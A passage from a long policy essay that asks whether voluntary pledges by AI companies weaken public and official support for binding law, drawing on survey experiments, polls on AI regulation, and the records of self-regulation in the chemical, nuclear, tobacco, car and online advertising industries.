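Participants in most of these experiments thought the nudge would cut pollution at least as much as the tax, which is badly wrong. In the last experiment, the researchers told one group how little the nudge would achieve. In that group, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who considered the nudge first without being told. Support for the nudge was similar, at 79 percent in the informed group and 82 percent in the other. This suggests that being frank about what a pledge will not achieve could keep it from displacing a law without making the pledge much less popular, though the companies and officials who announce pledges have no obvious reason to do this.

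People's own efforts can have the same effect as a small policy, which is relevant to messaging about user responsibility. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity. Roughly four years later, the political scientist Seth Werfel surveyed about 12,000 people there. Half of them ticked off the energy-saving actions they had taken. The others received either a description of the campaign without the checklist or no information about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*.

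Kubota (2017) reported in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts* that people who completed the checklist were about 13 percent less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. They were also more likely to consider individual action more important than government action. A checklist with one very easy action had no effect. But people who ticked a box stating that recycling was important were 15 percent less likely to support the tax, and this effect was largest among those who said they cared most about the environment. Werfel's explanation is that the surveys made people feel they had done enough. He also tested whether feeling morally good about themselves turned people against government action, but the results were inconclusive.

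An experiment in New Zealand supports the same conclusion. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes a survey of 1,846 owners of small rural properties, some of whom first read about the importance of individual action on energy and waste. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy but was less likely to lower their support for wildlife protection policies.

Later work has narrowed the finding. According to *Moderating spillover*, thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and can increase it. One condition for a reduction was that the policy's costs appeared to fall on individuals instead of industry. The Japanese tax and the fuel-price rises that Landcare Research asked about fit that condition, but most proposed AI safety rules do not, because companies would pay for the testing. Telling users to be careful with AI may therefore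 weaken demand for a law less than the Japanese result implies. The effect could be larger if companies also persuaded users that regulation would make AI products worse or more expensive.

Framing also seems to matter. In a review of this research, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, Raimi (2021) advises campaigners to present personal actions as steps towards a larger goal. Amodei presented the September 2026 accord in this way when he called it "a start", but no one has tested whether such a phrase changes how people respond to a company's promise.

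### The nearest evidence on AI

No one appears to have published an experiment that measures how seeing a pledge by AI companies affects people's support for a law. The closest is by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each participant saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop them, and whether they were national or international.

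People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred rules from governments to rules from firms, but only by about 3 points. Participants in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government rules, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference and Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms. For AI at work, participants overall had no clear preference between government and company rules.

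These results suggest that safety pledges could appeal to the public, because people care much more about safety than about who writes the rule. If the two preferences simply add together, a safety rule written by companies would beat an innovation rule written by a government by about 9 points. However, the survey mentioned only who would develop the rule, so participants may have pictured company-written rules that a government would enforce. Such rules would be much stronger than the White House or Seoul pledges.

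A pledge might also work by making people more trusting, but the evidence for this is thin. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people with high trust in AI itself may be less supportive of government intervention. Perhaps reassurance about the technology matters more than reassurance about the companies. But both results are correlations, and people who dislike regulation may already trust AI more.

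### American opinion since the first AI pledges

If real pledges had sharply reduced demand for a law, polls taken since 2023 should show some sign of it. Demand was high at the start. On 9 August 2023, less than three weeks after the first White House pledges, Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported that 82 percent of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. It also reported that 56 percent supported a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent opposed one.

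The best measure of change comes from the University of Maryland, whose researchers put the same proposals to Americans in March 2024 and again in the summer of 2025. Between the two surveys, companies made the Seoul commitments and published most of their safety frameworks. Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives these levels of support:

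| Proposal | March 2024 | July–August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before companies can use AI for decisions that affect people's lives | 81% | 79% |
| Government audits of such AI once in use | 77% | 78% |
| Disclosure to the government of how companies trained it | 72% | 74% |
| Ban on deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) in campaign advertising | 84% | 80% |
| Labels on all publicly shared deepfakes | 83% | 80% |
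| Treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire without human control | 81% | 74% |

The 2025 survey of 1,202 adults had a margin of error of 3 points, so most of these changes could be noise. Support fell most for the weapons treaty, and none of the main AI pledges dealt with weapons. Support for labelling, which the White House signers had promised to work on, fell 3 points.

Participants in this survey first read arguments for and against each proposal, so they were better informed than most voters. One argument against the rules for decision-making AI was that the private sector can address risks faster than the government can. This is essentially the case for relying on pledges. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulation convincing, while 77 to 84 percent found the arguments for it convincing. Many people evidently accepted the case for company action and still wanted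 a law.

Later polls asked about voluntary measures directly. In June 2026, an advocacy group surveyed 1,007 likely voters for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24. Only 16 percent wanted federal preemption that would bar states from regulating AI. Voters also preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8. The no-regulation option placed all responsibility on users, so messaging about user responsibility had not persuaded many people that it could replace a law.

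The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that chooses its questions with care, found that support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording. One of its comparisons resembles the environmental experiments in that a moderate option reduced support for a drastic one, though here the moderate option was also binding. Support for banning a local data centre was 57 percent when the alternative was a data centre without AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative came with mandatory safeguards.

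The public is also sceptical of companies that ask for regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports another June 2026 poll, of 1,690 adults, in which only 9 percent thought AI companies' regulatory proposals were mainly meant to protect the public.

None of this rules out an effect as large as the experiments found. Participants in an experiment have just read about a pledge, while most voters have probably never heard of the Seoul commitments. If a pledge lowers support for a law by 14 percentage points among people who learn of it, and one voter in ten learns of it, overall support falls by 1.4 points, which is too little for these polls to detect. Support also held steady while AI spread, and it might have risen without the pledges.

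Polls are also better at measuring which side people take than how much they would do about it. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, the threat of a law depends on whether people will spend the time and money to campaign for it. A pledge could therefore head off a law even if four fifths of the public still favoured regulation, as long as it persuaded a few thousand committed activists to work on something else. The fall among the Audubon affiliates is therefore more informative than a similar fall among the general public would be.

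All these polls predate the accord of September 2026, which may persuade people whom the 2023 pledges did not, because its signers agreed to use outside auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts to companies' self-assessments, and even to direct testing by the government. The Swiss participants also valued monitoring.

Opinion is only one influence on legislation. About four in five Americans supported government tests for decision-making AI in March 2024, and about as many did in August 2025, when Congress was still considering the proposal. The officials whom Malhotra and colleagues surveyed are closer to real decisions than ordinary voters are, but they too gave private opinions about invented programmes, without pressure from lobbyists, party leaders or other bills competing for time. Their answers make it plausible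 that a broad pledge weakens officials' personal support for a strict law, but they don't show how many votes it would change.

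## Measured results of voluntary programmes in other industries

A pledge that weakens support for a law may still be worth having if it reduces harm. Researchers have tested whether pledges do so mostly by studying pollution, because the compulsory reports of toxic releases from American factories cover both members and non-members of voluntary programmes. Figures that companies report voluntarily are less reliable. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite evidence that the greenhouse gas cuts American companies voluntarily reported may have been no more than greenwash.

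### Comparing members with similar non-members

In most of these studies, researchers measure the harm each company causes before and after a programme begins, then check whether members improved more than similar companies that stayed out. They use the non-members to estimate what the members would have done without the programme.

Companies choose whether to join a voluntary programme, which makes its effect hard to measure. Suppose ten chemical makers are already installing equipment that will cut their emissions by 30 percent, and ten others will cut theirs by 10 percent. If the first ten join a programme, anyone who simply compares the two groups will credit it with 20 percentage points of reduction that it did not cause. This is selection bias. It can also make a useful programme look useless if the companies that join are the ones struggling to cut emissions.

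One remedy is to compare each company with itself before and after joining. This removes any lasting difference between companies, but the estimate then rests only on those that join or leave during the study. Another is to find something that pushed a company to join without otherwise affecting the pollution being measured. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the working version of a study of the chemical industry by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, gives the example of Dow. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey might lead Dow to join a programme, which would also enrol its plant in Louisiana, which faced no such pressure. If the Louisiana plant then improves faster than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is a likely cause. The reasoning fails if Dow copies cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

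Neither remedy helps if the programme also changes how non-members behave. Companies that stay out may copy the members or attract more criticism, and comparing the two groups then understates the programme's effect.

### Responsible Care: pollution and accidents

The chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after the Bhopal leak. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so the disaster had hurt all the companies.

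The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. A company had to run a programme to reduce waste, for example, but could decide how large the reduction should be. It also assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

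King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's releases with the amount expected for its size and type of product. Members polluted more than similar firms at the start and then improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared the same firms as members and as non-members, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, but few firms had joined or left, so this test could easily have missed an effect.

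Over the same period, the industry's total toxicity-weighted releases fell by nearly half, which taken alone would make the programme look like a great success. King and Lenox found that improvement across the industry sped up after 1990, but the faster progress came from non-members. They suggest that Responsible Care may have drawn attention to the companies outside it. If so, the programme reduced harm by leading non-members to improve, and a comparison between members and non-members counts that improvement against it.

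In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), Gamper-Rabindran and Finger examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, using corrections like the one in the Dow example. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress. An earlier working version of the paper, with fewer plants, found no average effect in most tests and smaller increases in a few. The size of the increase is therefore uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

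Membership could raise pollution by relieving companies of pressure. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance because, after an accident or a lawsuit, a member can point out that it followed accepted practice. If outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones, a careless company gets this protection with little effort and has less reason to improve.

The results for accidents were much better. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3 percent. When they paired members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimate was only 0.66, or a reduction of about 15 percent if the underlying accident rate was the same. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180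 million a year.

Responsible Care, which had no outside inspectors, reduced accidents but not pollution. This is probably because an explosion damages the company's own plant and makes news that hurts the whole industry, while routine emissions usually do neither. King and Lenox note that the programme's purpose was to protect a shared reputation, which a trade association can do by changing how people see a problem without solving it. That is harder to do after an explosion. If the same holds for AI, voluntary effort will work better against dramatic failures than against harms that build up unnoticed.

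### The 33/50 programme and its inspectors

The federal 33/50 programme on seventeen toxic chemicals, which Maxwell and colleagues had also examined, was named for its goals of cutting releases from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Innes and Sam (2008) report in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* that participants' releases fell by 59.3 percent between 1990 and 1996, while non-participants' releases fell by 42.9 percent.

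Innes and Sam tried to estimate how much of this reduction was due to the programme. They followed 319 manufacturing firms from 1989 to 1995 and corrected for unobserved differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They estimated that joining cut releases by an amount equal to more than 45 percent of participants' 1990 emissions, with most of the effect in 1992, the first full year. In this sample, future participants had cut their releases by only 18.5 percent between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5 percent for the other firms. Critics had suspected the opposite, that firms joined because they had already made most of the cuts.

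Innes and Sam found that participants got relief from enforcement, although the EPA had said they would get "no relief from normal enforcement attention". A firm that had recently faced an enforcement action under the Clean Air Act was about 12 percentage points more likely to join. By 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a firm's facilities by 26 to 37 percent, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44 percent. These estimates control for each facility's releases of the targeted chemicals, so firms appear to have been rewarded for joining, beyond any reward for becoming cleaner.

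Innes and Sam regard lighter inspection of participants as a good bargain, since pollution fell and the government could spend less on oversight. The bargain is less attractive if participants used the lighter inspection to break rules on other pollutants. The prospect of lighter inspection may also explain why a programme with no penalties could change behaviour, because the agency that asked firms to volunteer also inspected them.

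Other studies found smaller effects or none. Vidovic and Khanna looked at 2,034 facilities whose parent companies had all joined 33/50. Some facilities had also made their own commitment to the EPA, but their releases fell no faster than those of the rest. This doesn't directly contradict Innes and Sam, because a company that joined might have cut pollution at all its plants, including those without their own commitments. Earlier estimates for whole firms also conflict. Innes and Sam cite one study that found an effect of just under 19 percent and another in which the effect disappeared after the researchers accounted for changes over time.

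The law would have required some of the reductions anyway, because governments were already phasing out two of the seventeen chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A review in the magazine Resources (2007) mentions a study that left out those two chemicals and found higher emissions among participants. The programme may well have reduced pollution, but nobody has settled by how much.

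### Early and late joiners

Climate Challenge was one of the voluntary programmes that followed the defeat of the Clinton administration's energy tax. In it, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry agreed to limit greenhouse gases. The president of the utilities' main trade association promised to continue such programmes "while opposing government and international mandates". Each utility set its own commitment for the year 2000, reported its own progress and could leave without penalty.

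In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2009) studied 132 large utilities. Of these, 62 joined a voluntary programme at its official ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. Participants as a whole did not cut carbon dioxide per unit of electricity significantly more than non-participants. Early joiners did, but late joiners did no better than non-participants.

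Delmas and Montes-Sancho put the early joiners' reduction at 14.1 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for all participants. But they illustrate it with a utility whose emissions rate falls by about 70 percent, which isn't believable, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Early joiners also differed from the rest before the programme began. They had spent more on controlling air pollution, belonged more often to the trade association and faced more pressure from politicians and regulators. Delmas and Montes-Sancho used such differences to predict which utilities would join, and then tested whether the predicted joiners had lower emissions. This method works only if political pressure affected emissions solely by making utilities join. A utility under pressure might have cut emissions anyway, so the programme's effect may be smaller than the result suggests.

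Utilities that joined late had invested less in pollution control than even those that never joined. By the time many of them signed, the government had announced that participants' pledges covered almost half of the cuts the United States had promised internationally, so another member that did nothing would hardly be noticed. Staying out had also become embarrassing. Nine months after the ceremony, a campaign group put Virginia Power on a list of the worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

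Criticising companies for staying out of a pledge can therefore bring in members that do nothing to reduce harm. These members still add to the pledge's breadth, which mattered most in the survey experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

### Promises that companies would have kept anyway

Some people suspected that AI companies had promised only testing they would have done anyway. A similar suspicion applies to the Public Health Responsibility Deal, which the British government launched in England in 2011. Companies, charities and public bodies signed pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. The health secretary, Andrew Lansley, expected "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation", according to *Comparative institutional analysis for public health*.

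The deal covered too many kinds of activity for a single measure like tons of pollution. For four of the pledges on physical activity, Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Getting England to be more physically active*, therefore first reviewed the evidence on whether the promised actions work. They then read the signatories' published plans and progress reports to judge whether the deal was likely to have led them to do things they would not otherwise have done.

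Suppose an employer has run a cycling scheme since 2009 and pledges in 2011 to encourage cycling to work. Even if the scheme is excellent and the employer fully keeps the pledge, the pledge has added nothing. It would still count as a success if evaluators checked only whether signatories kept their promises, and not whether the pledges led to anything new. Judging whether they did is difficult to do objectively, because companies write their own reports and may not say when or why they began a scheme.

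The choice of pledges was a further weakness. *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, an analysis of why the programme had so little impact, found that most of the signatories' pledges were unlikely to do much for health. Signatories favoured giving consumers information over measures with better evidence behind them, such as limits on their own marketing. Industry had a large say in which pledges were offered. Major industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the main steering group, and people from alcohol companies or their trade associations held 11 of the 15 seats on the alcohol group, including the chair.

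### The nuclear operators' institute

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied the institute for a 1994 book, considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

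INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other operators, who can recognise a badly run plant. The industry's mutual insurer takes the results into account when it sets premiums, so a poor rating costs money. Operators also have a strong reason to want honest inspections, because another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to this shared risk.

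The institute also has a regulator behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Responsible Care had no such arrangement. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited competition between them. A utility could therefore share what it knew about safety without losing customers to the company it helped.

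The evidence for INPO differs from the evidence on pollution because practically every operator belonged, which left no similar non-members for comparison, and because the regulator was active throughout. Rees could study how the institute worked from the inside, but nobody can say precisely how many accidents it prevented. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that comparison groups are often missing in concentrated industries, where almost all firms tend to adopt a programme at once. Frontier AI will have the same problem, since most of the leading companies have signed the same pledges.

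AI companies, like nuclear operators, face some risk from each other's failures. If one company's model caused a disaster, the public might well blame AI in general, and legislators would probably write rules for the whole industry. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) observes that an industry often bears the consequences of failed self-regulation collectively, which tempts each firm to free ride. That temptation is weaker where, as in AI, there are only a few large companies and each has a great deal to lose.

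But AI companies compete directly for customers, staff and investment. A moderate failure at one could benefit its rivals, because users can switch models far more easily than households can switch nuclear plants. Sharing a safety technique may also reveal something commercially useful. American nuclear operators also share financial risk, because federal law requires all of them to contribute to compensation if the damages from an accident at one reactor exceed its own insurance. The White House and Seoul pledges contain no similar requirement. A failure at one AI company would probably hurt the others most if it were catastrophic, and much less if it caused the everyday harms that a voluntary programme might also be expected to reduce.

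Companies whose reputations suffer from one another's accidents don't necessarily take real precautions. This shared exposure led chemical companies to form Responsible Care, as it led nuclear operators to form INPO, but Responsible Care's members could protect their common reputation with advertising as well as with cleaner plants. Inspectors and a regulator made it harder for INPO's members to substitute advertising for safety improvements.

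### What the more successful programmes had

| Programme | What members had to achieve | Outside check or pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, in its first decade | Adopt management practices; no set level of pollution | None required by the programme | Pollution no lower and perhaps higher; fewer accidents |
| 33/50 | National targets for named chemicals, set by the government | Compulsory public data; the same agency inspected the firms | Estimates range from no benefit to a cut of more than 45 percent |
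| Climate Challenge | Whatever each utility promised | The government reviewed utilities' own reports, with no penalties | No clear effect overall; a reduction among early joiners |
| Responsibility Deal | Pledges that signatories chose | Published progress reports | Little likely effect on health |
| INPO | Safe operation of each plant | Peer inspection, insurance and a regulator able to close plants | Rees judged it highly successful; no comparison group |

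The same federal database covered members of Responsible Care and participants in 33/50, so public data alone does not explain why some programmes worked better than others. 33/50 set a numerical goal for particular chemicals, and the EPA already had power over the firms it invited. Responsible Care asked companies to adopt management practices, which they could do on paper, and let them assess themselves.

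King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need explicit penalties from "informed outsiders", who must be independent enough to report a failure and know enough to recognise one. A trade association has trouble filling this role, partly because competition law can limit how far it may punish its members. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, which presents King's research, adds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and have clear and impartial ways of judging compliance. Responsible Care moved in this direction by requiring independent certification of every member from 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

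These conclusions come from a handful of programmes that differed in many ways, and Responsible Care's record on accidents is an exception. Stronger incentives also don't guarantee large reductions. Denmark gave energy-intensive firms a rebate on a carbon tax if they agreed to save energy, and could reclaim all of it if they didn't, but Resources puts the reductions at only 2 to 8 percent. Across the energy programmes it reviewed, the typical effect was about 5 percent, and stronger incentives raised participation more than they raised what each participant achieved. Resources says voluntary programmes make sense where a law lacks support or would take a long time, but are hard to justify where society clearly wants major changes in behaviour.

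## What became of proposed laws after industries promised to regulate themselves

Whether a small cut in harm was worth accepting in place of a law depends on what happened to that law. In four well-documented cases, an industry made its promise while a government was preparing rules: American cigarette makers in 1964, German industry in 1995, European carmakers in 1998 and American online advertisers in 2000. The questions for each case are what law the government was preparing, what the industry promised, who gave the promise as a reason to wait, what law followed and when, and what harm the delay did.

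### The cigarette advertising code of 1964

On 11 January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General reported that smoking was a health hazard. Within two days the FTC was planning curbs that went well beyond a warning on packets, according to Realtime 1960s' *FTC Plans Curbs on Cigarette Ads* (1964). It hoped to stop advertisements from presenting smoking as pleasant, sociable or sophisticated, and was considering a ban on ads that featured athletes or appealed to the young.

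That spring the nine major cigarette makers announced an advertising code that covered many of the same subjects. They would drop athletes' testimonials, models who looked younger than 25, and any claim that smoking was essential to success or sexual attraction. An administrator with no ties to the industry could veto any advertisement and impose penalties of up to $100,000. Time called the code "a clear attempt to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls. The companies had first made sure the Justice Department would not prosecute them under competition law for agreeing on the code.

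Despite the code, the FTC issued a rule in June 1964 requiring a health warning on packets and in advertising. Congress overrode the rule with a law passed in 1965. The House wanted to bar the FTC permanently from requiring warnings in advertising. In May 1965 the FTC's chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, asked the Senate to leave the agency free to act but was willing to accept a three-year moratorium, according to the University of Delaware Library. The law put a warning on packets from January 1966, in milder words than some of the alternatives, according to EBSCO, and kept warnings out of advertising until July 1969. A New York Times editorial, quoted in a history at the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, called the law "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation".

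When those advertising provisions were about to expire, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, proposed a much harsher rule that would ban cigarette commercials from radio and television. Congress enacted a broadcast ban in 1970. Even then, it required agencies to give it six months' notice of any new policy on cigarette advertising, according to the Byrd Center's *The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act of 1970*. Health warnings began appearing in the remaining cigarette advertisements in 1972, nearly eight years after the FTC first ordered them.

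The code lost its force much sooner. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, ran it at first, but its limits were difficult to interpret and enforce, according to EBSCO. Richards, Tye and Fischer reviewed the code's first 32 years in *The tobacco industry's code of advertising in the United States*. They found that the companies regularly violated its main provisions and quietly dismantled its enforcement soon after adopting it. The 1990 version had no enforcement provisions. Throughout, the industry cited the code when resisting local, state and federal controls.

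How much the code contributed to the 1965 law is uncertain. Tobacco-growing states had powerful friends in Congress, who might have overridden the FTC anyway. The industry's intentions are clearer, at least for later years and other countries, because its private papers have since come out:

- In 1969 West German manufacturers were prepared to give up television advertising if the pressure for legislation became too great, according to a British American Tobacco memo cited in *Inhaling Democracy*. The law of 1974 banned cigarette advertising on television and radio, and was far milder than the industry had expected.
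- A planning document of 1989, written for a large company based in Britain, showed that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements didn't work. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* reports that they promoted such agreements to prevent mandatory rules and to gain credibility with governments.
- In 2000, when health officials in Lebanon were discussing an advertising ban, industry representatives planned to offer a list of voluntary concessions. They hoped to "put the matter to bed" for many years, as *The tobacco industry's thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* records.

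### German industry's climate declaration of 1995

In the early 1990s the German government was considering a tax on carbon and energy, and an ordinance that would make industrial plants reuse their waste heat. Little happened until a United Nations climate conference in Berlin approached. The government needed something to present there, so it threatened to introduce both measures. In March 1995, a month before the conference, fifteen industry associations promised instead to cut carbon dioxide emissions by "up to 20 percent" from 1987 levels by 2005.

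A cut of 1 percent would have satisfied the literal wording. Nearly all the associations also promised to cut emissions per unit of output, so their total emissions could rise if production grew. The declaration set no targets for individual companies and included no monitoring or penalties. The European Environment Agency's *Germany*, a case study based partly on interviews with those involved, lists preventing the ordinance and avoiding the tax as the first two reasons for joining. Most associations made their targets conditional on avoiding both, and the electricity producers also wanted the government not to close nuclear plants early.

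Kübler (1998), in *German Industry's Declaration on Climate Protection*, calculated that German industry had met most of its revised commitments for 2005 by 1994 and 1995, before signing them. Some of the improvement came from closing and refitting factories in the former East Germany. Interviewees told the European Environment Agency that industry associations had often chosen targets because they would be easy to reach.

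The government dropped the heat ordinance and put off the tax. It said it would turn to regulation and taxes if the pledge proved to be little more than business as usual, which critics already said it was. In response to this criticism, the associations improved the pledge in 1996 by removing the words "up to", moving the starting year to 1990 and accepting an outside research institute to verify the results. Twelve of them also added targets for total emissions. Unlike the cigarette code, which became weaker, the German pledge became stronger after the threat of a law had receded.

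Germany introduced an energy tax in April 1999, after a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens won power. *Germany's ecotax reform 1999-2003* (Goerres, 2005) describes how the government raised the tax in steps until 2003, mostly on transport fuels, and used the revenue to lower the cost of employing people. Manufacturers paid only 20 percent of the agreed rates on fuels and electricity, according to *Taxing reforms* (India Environment Portal). In November 2000 industry promised deeper cuts in CO2 emissions, and in return the government agreed to postpone regulation and take industry's contribution into account in the tax (IEA, *Agreement with Industry on CO2 Emissions Cuts*, 2017).

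The tax therefore took about four years to arrive, and it was light on the companies that had made the pledge. The European Environment Agency expected that either of the original measures would have cut emissions more than the declaration did, but it had no data to estimate how much more.

### The carmakers' promise of 1998

European environment ministers wanted the average new car to emit no more than 120 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament talked of 90. In 1998 the carmakers' association, ACEA, promised an average of 140 grams by 2008.

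The negotiations were secret, and the public archives on them are still closed. *Beyond Voluntary* (Milor, 2025) reconstructs them from the papers of the French carmaker PSA, which include many of ACEA's own. These papers leave little doubt about the industry's motive. In 1995 ACEA decided to use an earlier, weaker commitment only for private lobbying in Brussels. In 1997 it offered 155 grams, measured with an outgoing test that gave lower readings. This was equivalent to 169 grams on the new test, and the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, rejected the offer as business as usual. The German carmakers' association then urged a better offer because "mere stalling is no longer sufficient".

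In February 1998 the Commission showed the carmakers what a directive might contain, including financial penalties for models that used a lot of fuel and bans on selling them. It also said it would accept no average above 140 grams. Three weeks later ACEA offered 140 grams. The companies worried most that a directive would have to go through Parliament, whose involvement, according to a Renault executive, "makes it uncontrollable".

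ACEA, the European carmakers' association, wrote in its commitment that the promise would be a "complete and sufficient substitute" for new regulation of carbon dioxide as long as carmakers kept it. The European Commission (1999) formally recommended that ACEA's members reach 140 grams per kilometre "collectively". German makers of large cars had insisted on a collective target because they feared being singled out as "black sheep". ACEA reported one figure for all its members, so outsiders could not tell from that figure which companies were falling behind.

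Yet Milor rejects the usual story that the industry outwitted the regulators. Officials who could have drafted a law helped head it off. The Commission's industry department proposed a voluntary agreement, and ACEA's president asked whether it would be better to stick to national agreements. The department had told the carmakers early on that it would reconsider the 120-gram target if they could show it was unworkable. It preferred a pledge partly because that kept the Commission's environment department and Parliament out.

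The average new car sold in the EU emitted 153.6 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 2008, down from 186.5 in 1995. According to DieselNet's *EU*, none of the three associations that had made the promise, including the Japanese and Korean carmakers who had joined under pressure, reached 140 on time. A Commission source had already told the trade press that the likely failure was common knowledge at the Commission but "politically incorrect" to mention, according to Just Auto's *Cars won't make '08 CO2 goal*. The official monitoring reports were also repeatedly late, according to *EU Climate Policy for Passenger Cars* by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

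The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) then set a binding limit in April 2009, requiring improvements in car technology to bring the average down to 130 grams by 2012. The deadline for the old goal of 120 grams had already slipped from 2005 to 2010 and then to 2012.

This is the one case where the effect of the delay can be roughly estimated. Milor found that the Commission would have put the same figure, 140 grams, in a draft directive. If a directive had achieved 140 by 2008, the average new car would have emitted 13.6 grams less per kilometre. For a car driven 15,000 kilometres a year, that is about 200 kilograms of carbon dioxide, or 200,000 tonnes a year for every million cars. The true figure could be lower, since a directive might also have fallen behind schedule, or higher, since Parliament might have demanded a stricter limit. In 1998 Parliament demanded stricter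 limits on other exhaust pollutants, which the EU regulated by directive, and the resulting limits were stricter than those first planned.

### The online advertisers' code of 2000

By the late 1990s a few American companies were placing banner advertisements across thousands of websites and recording which pages people visited. In November 1999 they formed the Network Advertising Initiative to write a privacy code. *Privacy Standards Emerge for Online Profiling*, a note to clients from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the companies as "seeking to avoid new federal privacy regulations".

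The FTC changed its advice to Congress several times. In 1999 it considered a general online privacy law unnecessary for the time being. In May 2000 it told Congress that legislation was necessary (FTC, 2000). FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation* reported the change. In June the FTC made no recommendation on advertisers' profiling because it was still discussing their code with them. In July it praised the finished code but also asked for a law.

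The code was quite demanding. Companies would make websites tell visitors about the tracking and let them refuse it, and would not use identifiable medical or financial data for profiling. Either an independent programme would enforce these rules or the companies would publish the results of outside audits. The FTC's *Online Profiling* (2000) called the scheme "solid" but still called for legislation as a backstop. Members served over 90 percent of the market, but only a law could bind the rest, along with new companies and any members that dropped out. Companies could have complied with the proposed law by following an approved code, as they can under the children's privacy Act.

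Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented and used the same figure to argue the opposite, that a whole industry should not be burdened to reach the 10 percent that had not joined. He wanted to give the code a chance first. Malhotra and colleagues' experiments would predict this reaction to near-universal membership.

Parts of the press missed the request for a law. E-Commerce Times ran the headline *FTC Backs Away from Net Privacy Regulation* above an article in which an FTC official called legislation necessary. An advertising industry group rejoiced, according to ClickZ's *Industry Reacts to FTC Online Profiling Report*. In October 2001 a new FTC chairman, Timothy Muris, said it was too soon for broad privacy legislation and promised to enforce existing laws more vigorously. Congress passed no general law on online profiling in the next two decades. It is hard to say how much harm resulted,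 because people don't agree on how to measure the harm that profiling does.

### Film ratings

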